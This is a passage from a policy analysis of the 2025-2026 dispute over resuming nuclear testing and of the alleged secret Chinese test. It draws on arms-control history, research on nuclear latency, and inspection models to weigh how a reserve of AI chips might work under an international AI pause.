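The present dispute over nuclear testing began on October 29, 2025, when President Trump wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programs, he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Officials could not agree on what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that this department, previously called the Department of Defense, tests missiles, while the Energy Department is responsible for nuclear explosions. Russia had just announced tests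 of two delivery systems, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. The tests involved no nuclear explosion, so Trump might have meant that the United States would test its delivery systems too.

Trump's officials did not settle whether the planned tests would involve nuclear explosions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called resuming testing "very responsible", as Losey reports, but Energy Secretary Chris Wright said on November 2 that the tests were "not nuclear explosions" and would check the other parts of a weapon. In a television interview broadcast at about the same time, Trump said that Russia and China were testing secretly underground "and we're gonna test also", according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

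Russia prepared for the more alarming interpretation. On November 5, Defense Minister Andrei Belousov recommended preparing for full-scale nuclear tests immediately and said the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya could be ready quickly. President Vladimir Putin asked officials for proposals but did not order a test. *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*, from AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, notes that Russia withdrew its ratification of the comprehensive test ban in 2023 but said it would test only if the United States did so first.

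American law does little to prevent a nuclear test. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the defense bill for fiscal year 2026 would keep a ban on American tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". The newspaper argued that North Korea had already met this condition with its six tests between 2006 and 2017. The wording goes back to a 1992 law with a cutoff date of September 30, 1996, so on the same reading India and Pakistan had already met it in 1998. Presidents have therefore been legally free to test for most of the moratorium and have chosen not to. According to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), officials in Trump's first administration debated a test in 2020 to gain leverage over Russia and China in arms talks, but did not carry one out.

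### The charge against China

The United States made its detailed accusation against China three months after the order. On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear explosion on June 22, 2020. He said China was also preparing tests with yields equal to hundreds of tons of TNT. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States directly accused China of violating its obligations under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

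China and the United States have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) but not ratified it, and it is not in force. Signatories still have a duty not to undermine it. In 2016 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including both countries, said that any nuclear test explosion would "defeat the object or purpose of the treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026).

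The public evidence for the alleged Chinese test is a magnitude 2.75 tremor, recorded by a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site. Christopher Yeaw, a U.S. assistant secretary of state, saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, was less sure. He said in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) that the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion, but that a weak signal from a single station could also come from an earthquake.

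The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the international monitoring network, found two very small events 12 seconds apart. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that a Chinese ambassador had disputed the American charge by citing the organization's initial statement that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. But the network can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tons or more, and both events were far below that, so the network's data cannot rule out a small test.

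The size of any explosion is also uncertain. Dando thought the tremor would correspond to perhaps tens of tons of TNT if the device had been packed tightly in rock. The United States says China used *decoupling*, setting off a device inside a large underground chamber to muffle the shock. A 2012 National Academies report cited by Liang found that this could reduce the apparent yield in hard rock by a factor of 20 to 40. An explosion that looked like 10 tons could then have been 200 to 400 tons.

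That difference affects how much China could have gained. According to the same report, tests below 100 tons help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 and 1,000 tons can help designers improve more advanced ones. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear weapons at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the charge seriously, partly because satellite images show new buildings and at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur, though these could also be used for experiments the treaty permits. As of mid-February, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a Polish analysis.

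The Joint Chiefs of Staff foresaw this kind of dispute in 1963 and asked for a willingness to act without conclusive proof. In this case the government says it has enough evidence to act, but more than five years passed between the tremor and the order to test.

### Where things stood in December 2026

No country has openly carried out a nuclear explosion since North Korea's test in September 2017, so the United States has not openly acted on its threat to resume testing. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said on October 9 in the group's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that no state was openly violating the treaty. *30 years later* (2026), from the international doctors' movement IPPNW, makes the stronger claim that all signatories are complying, which nobody can establish while the charge against China is unresolved.

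In mid-November, officials were still describing new nuclear tests as a future possibility. Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian envoy, said that testing might resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would then respond (Москва 24, *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире*, 2026). Aircraft and ships had gathered near Novaya Zemlya in August, but Нильсен linked them to flights of the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile (*Россия готовится к новому сезону испытаний «Буревестника»*, 2026).

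The American government has done little in public to carry out Trump's order. Brandon Williams, now the head of NNSA, told senators at his confirmation hearing that he would "not advise" a return to explosive testing (Exchange Monitor). The agency requested 35 percent more money for weapons work in fiscal year 2027 but no separate amount for nuclear tests (ExchangeMonitor 2026, *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item*). In May, Wright again said that explosive tests were unnecessary, although he and Williams acknowledged that the president could order one (Salem 2026, *Wright*). By August, Yeaw was arguing that the suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume testing (Salem 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). Even after a clear order from Trump, a fully instrumented underground test would probably be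 at least two years away.

The United States has accused China of cheating, but it has a good reason to hesitate before testing in response. It has carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and China 45, so Chinese scientists would probably learn more from each new one. If an American test led China to test openly, it could help China.

The United States has put some effort into detection instead. In September, the NNSA set off a chemical explosion in Nevada to help scientists recognize decoupled tests. Better monitoring cannot undo anything China learned in 2020, but it would make another secret test riskier.

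If the treaty were in force, inspectors could visit a suspected site at short notice. In November about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, practiced such an inspection in Namibia. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, described the exercise to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

The United States and China have also held preliminary talks about visiting each other's nuclear sites, an idea China first raised in 2026, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The talks covered national laboratories, and the United States was also willing to discuss test sites, according to *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社). The threat to test may have encouraged China to make the offer, but China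 could equally have made it to rebut the American charge. China still refuses talks that might limit the growth of its arsenal.

### Balance without compliance

| | Battleships | INF Treaty | Iran deal | Nuclear testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged breach | Japan, outside the treaty, builds oversized ships | Russia tests a banned missile | The United States leaves and restores sanctions | China carries out a small secret test |
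| Preparation | Escalator clause; adaptable gun design | Missile research from 2017 | Centrifuges in monitored storage | Nevada site and laboratories; no separate test budget |
| From breach to decision | 5 months | About 10 years | 1 year | More than 5 years |
| From decision or exit to first result | 3 months to a new limit; almost 5 years to a ship | 16 days to a test flight; over 3 years to a first battery | 54 days to the first breach of a limit | No test after 13 months |
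| Balance restored? | Partly, and late | Partly, and late | No | Not attempted so far |
| Compliance restored? | No | No | No | No sign so far |

In the first two cases, resumption gave the injured countries back some of what they had lost through restraint, as American nuclear testing did in 1962 after the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. But it did not bring the other party back within the limits in any of the cases. Japan wanted larger ships than the treaty allowed, Russia wanted its missile, and the United States wanted a stricter deal with Iran. A threat to return to competition has little effect on a government that already prefers competition to the agreement.

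Of these attempts, only Iran's was designed mainly to restore compliance. Iran acted gradually and offered to reverse its steps, but it ended up with neither the benefits of the deal nor a secure nuclear program. Resumption is a much safer response for a country that is too strong to attack. Iran's opponents could attack its program, whereas an attack on American shipyards in 1938 or American missile ranges in 2019 was unlikely.

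The delays before a decision are the most worrying part of the record for an AI pause. In Gan's baseline, the injured country has at most 12 months from the start of a secret program to discover it and restart its own work. In two of the four cases, governments took more than five years to decide, mostly because the evidence emerged slowly or was open to dispute. Ready chips can shorten the restart, but not the time officials spend deciding whether a violation has happened and whether it is serious enough to answer.

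These cases are few and not a random sample. Each is well known because an agreement ran into trouble and a government resumed the restricted activity or threatened to. A threat that worked would have left no violation to study, so the record probably makes readiness look less effective than it is. The record also leaves out governments that found a violation and chose not to respond in kind, such as the United States, which did not restart its own biological weapons program after it learned that the Soviet Union had secretly kept a very large one.

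## How a hedge affects rivals' behavior and trust

A readiness hedge that works may go unused for decades while the treaty holds, leaving other governments to guess what it is for. They might see it as a precaution and conclude that cheating would gain them little, or they might see it as an attempt to get a head start on the restricted activity and begin preparing to do the same.

### The security dilemma

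A country that arms to protect itself usually makes its neighbors less safe. If they arm in response, it may end up no safer than before. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*, and it can trap governments that all want peace. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that its severity depends on two variables: whether other countries can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and whether attack has the advantage over defense, so that striking first pays. Together they give four situations:

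| | Striking first pays | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Very dangerous: even a peaceful government has reason to act first | Governments are suspicious, but can afford to wait |
| **Preparations look different** | An aggressor gives itself away, so others get some warning | Safest |

With standby capacity, striking first mostly means restarting first. It can also mean destroying the other side's capacity before anyone uses it.

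A nuclear test site does badly on the first variable because a crew rehearsing a response to a foreign test flies the same aircraft and sets up the same instruments as a crew planning to test first. But a country gains fairly little by resuming tests first, since designers need years to turn test data into weapons and the other side can test in the meantime. Test sites therefore belong in the top right corner of the table, where governments are suspicious but have time to respond.

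AI chips are harder to classify. A store of switched-off chips looks less threatening than a running data center, because chips without power cannot train anything and an inspector can check whether they have power. But the inspector cannot tell from the chips whether their owner plans to respond to a breakout or start one. The advantage of restarting first depends on how fast AI would then improve. If a rival had a year to catch up, a chip store would resemble a test site. If a country could go from existing models to superintelligence in a few weeks, whoever restarted first might win outright, and the store would fall into the most dangerous category. If a pause let compute grow, a store could move from the first case to the second while the pause was still in force.

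*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a formal model of two countries that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. As attack gets easier, the countries' welfare first falls and then rises, so they are worst off somewhere in the middle. This offers little reassurance about a pause, because war is still likely when attack is easiest.

### Does latency deter attack or invite it?

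The closest statistical evidence comes from countries that could build nuclear weapons but have not. Researchers usually call a country "latent" if it runs plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, since getting this material is the hardest step toward a bomb.

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) lists 241 such plants built between 1939 and 2012 in 31 countries, only 10 of which went on to build nuclear weapons. It also examines pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000 to see whether one started a militarized dispute with the other, which can be a threat, a show of force or an attack. With other factors held at their averages, a country that had a working plant but no bomb was nearly 40 percent less likely to be the target of a dispute. The likelihood was already low, because most pairs of countries have no dispute in most years.

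Latent countries also seemed 77 percent more likely to start disputes. That result was no longer statistically significant once Fuhrmann and Tkach accounted for active weapons programs. They called their findings preliminary and did not claim that latency caused the difference.

Mehta and Whitlark came close to the opposite conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*. They also measured latency by enrichment and reprocessing plants, but they looked at a wider range of military and bargaining outcomes. They found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence", and they expected Iran's enrichment program to do the country's economy and security more harm than good after the 2015 deal. The two studies may disagree partly because they examined different outcomes, since a country can attract sanctions and still face fewer military disputes. But their findings on deterrence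 do conflict.

In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann (2024) doubts that either study, one of which he co-wrote, can show cause and effect. Countries that build these plants may differ from others in ways that affect how often they face threats. For example, a rich country with a powerful ally can more easily afford an enrichment plant and is a less tempting target. The studies also average across very different programs.

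His book *Influence without Arms* tries to address both problems. Its statistical chapter, *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann 2024), uses a research design meant to isolate the effect of gaining nuclear latency on fatal disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and deployments of American troops. The book adds 20 case studies. *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann 2025) summarizes the finding that the effect depends on whether the program is restrained. Fuhrmann calls a program unrestrained if leaders have decided to build the bomb, have made it a high national priority with broad domestic support and do not intend to turn back.

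Among countries with the plants, those with restrained programs had fewer crises, and their adversaries were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Those with unrestrained programs got less reliable deterrence and risked preventive attacks and arms races. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking a rival's nuclear plants.

This is a plausible way to reconcile the earlier studies, but restraint is partly a matter of intention, which rivals have to guess without the archives that historians later use to classify a program. In April 2025 Fuhrmann judged that Iran had the technology for this kind of deterrence, but that some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to build a bomb. Israel attacked two months later. The attack fits his theory and also shows that a country's safety can depend on what its enemies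 believe about its plans. In August 2026 he still listed reassurance as one of three conditions for success, alongside the means to make bomb material and high stakes (Fuhrmann 2026, *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*).

### From latent states to treaty partners

Most countries in these studies wanted to deter an invasion or get more protection from an ally, whereas a readiness hedge is meant to deter cheating. Its closest match is what Fuhrmann calls *deterrence by proliferation*, in which a country threatens to build nuclear weapons if another country does. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said in 1961 that if Israel built atomic weapons, Egypt would get them too, whatever it took. This implied that Egypt would forgo them as long as Israel did.

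The finding that adversaries of restrained latent states arm less often is therefore the most useful for treaty design, and it supports keeping a hedge. A threat to arm in response can still fail, as Nasser's did with Israel, which most observers believed had a bomb by 1967. It can also fail because of a third country. North Korea probably expected its first nuclear test, in 2006, to make South Korea want a bomb, but it tested anyway because it was more worried about the United States. Similarly, a party to an AI pause might restart because it feared an outsider's project, even if its treaty partner was ready to restart in response.

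The findings on preventive attack apply less to a pause between the United States and China. Governments have bombed the nuclear plants of weaker countries that had no nuclear weapons, but bombing a nuclear power's chip storage site would be far more dangerous.

The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that a country very close to a bomb has trouble convincing others that it will stop there. Fuhrmann disagrees and thinks that being closer generally helps, provided the country can still reassure its rivals. Under a treaty, a short restart delay makes the threat to resume more believable and the promise not to resume less believable. Both effects are likely to be present, and the statistics do not show at what point one outweighs the other.

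Some states with a latent nuclear capability are already treaty parties. Japan belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts inspections, yet American intelligence estimated in 1999 that it could build a crude bomb within a year. The treaty has survived Japan's latent capability for decades, helped by an American promise to defend Japan.

Argentina and Brazil are a better model of two equals. Both developed enrichment under military governments, and each worried about the other's intentions. In 1991 they set up a joint agency whose inspectors check both countries' nuclear materials. Both kept enrichment technology, and neither has built a bomb. But by 1991 elected governments had replaced the generals and relations were already improving, so the inspections may have mostly confirmed existing trust.

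### Three busy test sites

The nuclear test sites of Russia, China and the United States offer more direct evidence of suspicion. In September 2023 Jeffrey Lewis, an American nuclear weapons expert, described "worrisome levels of activity" at all three, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of articles and podcasts. The satellite images he relied on, which his team gave to CNN, showed new tunnels, roads and buildings.

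Each government has a lawful explanation for the work, because all three say they are allowed to carry out subcritical experiments, which produce no nuclear explosion. The United States has been enlarging the underground laboratory in Nevada where its scientists do these experiments. In satellite images, a new tunnel for such experiments looks much like one for a small nuclear test. The work could also be ordinary maintenance, or a hedge in case another country tests first.

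Governments have tended to assume the worst of each other. In 2019 at least part of the US intelligence community concluded that Russia was carrying out very low-yield nuclear tests. In 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported that China might be doing the same, citing a State Department report. According to Arms Control Wonk, the report did not quite say that. That spring US officials discussed conducting a nuclear test. The 2025 US order on testing and Russia's reaction followed the same pattern.

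This looks like a security dilemma, although it took accusations and a presidential order, as well as tunnels, to create it. No government has openly tested in response, as Jervis's table would predict where preparations look alike but going first gains little.

The United States has tried to calm some of these fears. In early 2024, NNSA let a group of independent experts, including Lewis, tour the Nevada site and see one of its tunnels. Such a visit shows only what is in a tunnel on one day, and skeptical Russian or Chinese officials might want to send their own people. The United States and China are discussing reciprocal visits, which might let China do this. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pushing for the exchange.

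Moscow could see much more of the American rehearsals of the 1960s, since newspapers reported some of the plans in advance. The Soviet Union stayed in the treaty and never tested in the atmosphere again, so the exercises did not drive it out. American officials had helped by explaining the policy in public and saying what would trigger it. Both countries could also keep testing underground, so neither had to fear falling far behind if the other resumed atmospheric tests. But Soviet conduct alone cannot show whether leaders in Moscow saw the exercises as a precaution or a threat.

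### What inspectors would learn

Letting a rival inspect is the obvious way to reduce suspicion, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it is also the main obstacle to agreements. A government can nearly always prove that it is complying by giving inspectors enough access. However, inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. An agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

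Coe and Vaynman set this out in a model in which one country might arm in secret and the other monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first country complies if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, *G* is the gain from success and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, since it forfeits the deal if it is caught or if it succeeds and reveals its new weapon.

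Standby capacity raises *λ*, because a country with crews and equipment ready is more likely to finish before anyone notices. As an illustration, suppose that success is worth five times the reward for compliance and an attempt costs a tenth of that reward. With everything else fixed, the monitoring requirement rises steeply:

| Chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period | Share of unfinished efforts that monitoring must expose |
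|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 15% | 59% |

A country that improves its readiness therefore has to accept more intrusive inspection if it wants its rival to stay as confident as before.

Iraq in the 1990s shows how rivals can misread secrecy. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it kept inspectors out of presidential palaces and security offices. The office that had hidden the weapons work also guarded Saddam Hussein. He had good reason to fear what inspectors might pass on, because the CIA was helping his opponents and had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he still had something to hide.

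An inspection that reassures a rival that a reserve is no threat can also reveal that the reserve is too weak to deter. In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty opposed inspections of armaments partly because they would show how low British stocks had fallen. The minister in charge of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". A government that had neglected its hedge would have the same problem. If Soviet inspectors had toured the American atmospheric test program in 1975, they would have found that Safeguard C was close to an empty promise.

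In the early 1980s, during negotiations over the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. Negotiators later settled on narrower access. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

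A chip store suits this kind of limited inspection. Meters on the power supply and network cables could show that the chips were idle without revealing anything about their software or data. Chips that serve customers are much harder to check, because an inspector has to learn something about what they are computing, some of which will be commercially valuable or secret military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general difficulty of limiting a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Cold storage is easier to trust because the chips are switched off, which also makes them slow to restart.

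Inspectors would also learn where the store was. Fuhrmann points out that scattered facilities are harder to destroy, and that small equipment can be moved or hidden. One Iraqi scientist, for example, buried centrifuge parts under a rosebush in his garden. This favors many small stores, as does Schelling's argument that disarmed countries are safer when no single attack can stop one of them from rearming. But many small stores require more access to inspect than a few large ones, and they make an undeclared store easier to miss. A few large stores seem better between nuclear powers, which have strong reasons not to bomb each other.

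Coe and Vaynman check their theory against Iraq, the interwar talks and the Cold War. These cases are not a random sample, though their arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. A more serious problem for this subject is that they assume a compliant country never appears to be cheating, though they acknowledge that false alarms make agreements harder to sustain. The three test sites have produced many ambiguous signals, and a large stock of AI chips would probably produce more.

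### Making a reserve less alarming

A country can declare its hedge openly, as the United States did with Safeguard C and Iran did with the centrifuges it stored under the 2015 deal. A declaration is informative because countries with something to hide tend to build in secret. Twenty-one of the 31 countries in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data built at least one covert plant, and all 21 arguably had a weapons program. *Atomic Ambiguity*, by Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, links openly built laboratory-scale plants with greater cooperation from the United States. But a declared hedge won't reassure rivals who suspect an undeclared one as well.

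Inspecting a hedge has precedents in the INF Treaty, in the agency that Argentina and Brazil share, and at the nuclear test sites themselves. In the 1980s, arguments over Soviet cheating stalled a 1974 treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured an explosion at the other's test site to compare ways of checking the limit, and the Senate approved the treaty two years later. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspectorate that would report only whether a party was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to keep their secrets, and Iraq had reason not to trust its inspectors to do that.

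**Equalizing restart times.** If two countries each need six months to restart and two months to notice the other's preparations, either could gain the same two-month lead by cheating, so neither has a special reason to fear the other. The 2015 Iran deal regulated restart time for only one side. Restart times would be hard to equalize for AI because countries differ in their chips, power supplies and staff, and because a restart time is only an estimate until a country actually restarts.

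**Building in a delay.** If both countries in this example needed 12 months instead of six, a cheat would still finish only two months ahead. But the other side would have ten months of warning before the cheat finished instead of four, which leaves more time for talks or pressure. The delay has to be physical, because a cheat could ignore a waiting period written into a treaty. Engineers could keep the chips in a building without enough power and store the network equipment under seal somewhere else. Iran's stored centrifuges were a weak version of this kind of delay.

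A delay becomes dangerous if one side has hidden chips. The cheat could start training at once while the honest country was still connecting cables. In Gan's model, even a two-month restart delay considerably shortens the life of an agreement, so the cheat's head start could make the hedge useless. A built-in delay therefore makes sense only after inspectors have accounted for nearly all the chips.

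Fuhrmann counts avoiding purely military explosives work and leaving a test site unprepared among the signs of restraint. Keeping readiness separate from active weapons research would also help inspectors, who would come across fewer unrelated secrets. The United States has mostly combined the two. Its weapons laboratories maintained readiness for atmospheric tests with staff who were also testing underground, and the Nevada site is now used for both weapons research and readiness to test, which is one reason its tunnels are so hard to interpret.

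Mixing the two had a practical reason, since staff and equipment with no other work did not last. For AI, the hardware is easier to separate than the staff. A government could keep its reserve chips far from any research center, with no trained models on site. The engineers who might use the chips could meanwhile work on safety or on existing models, under the agreement's ordinary monitoring.
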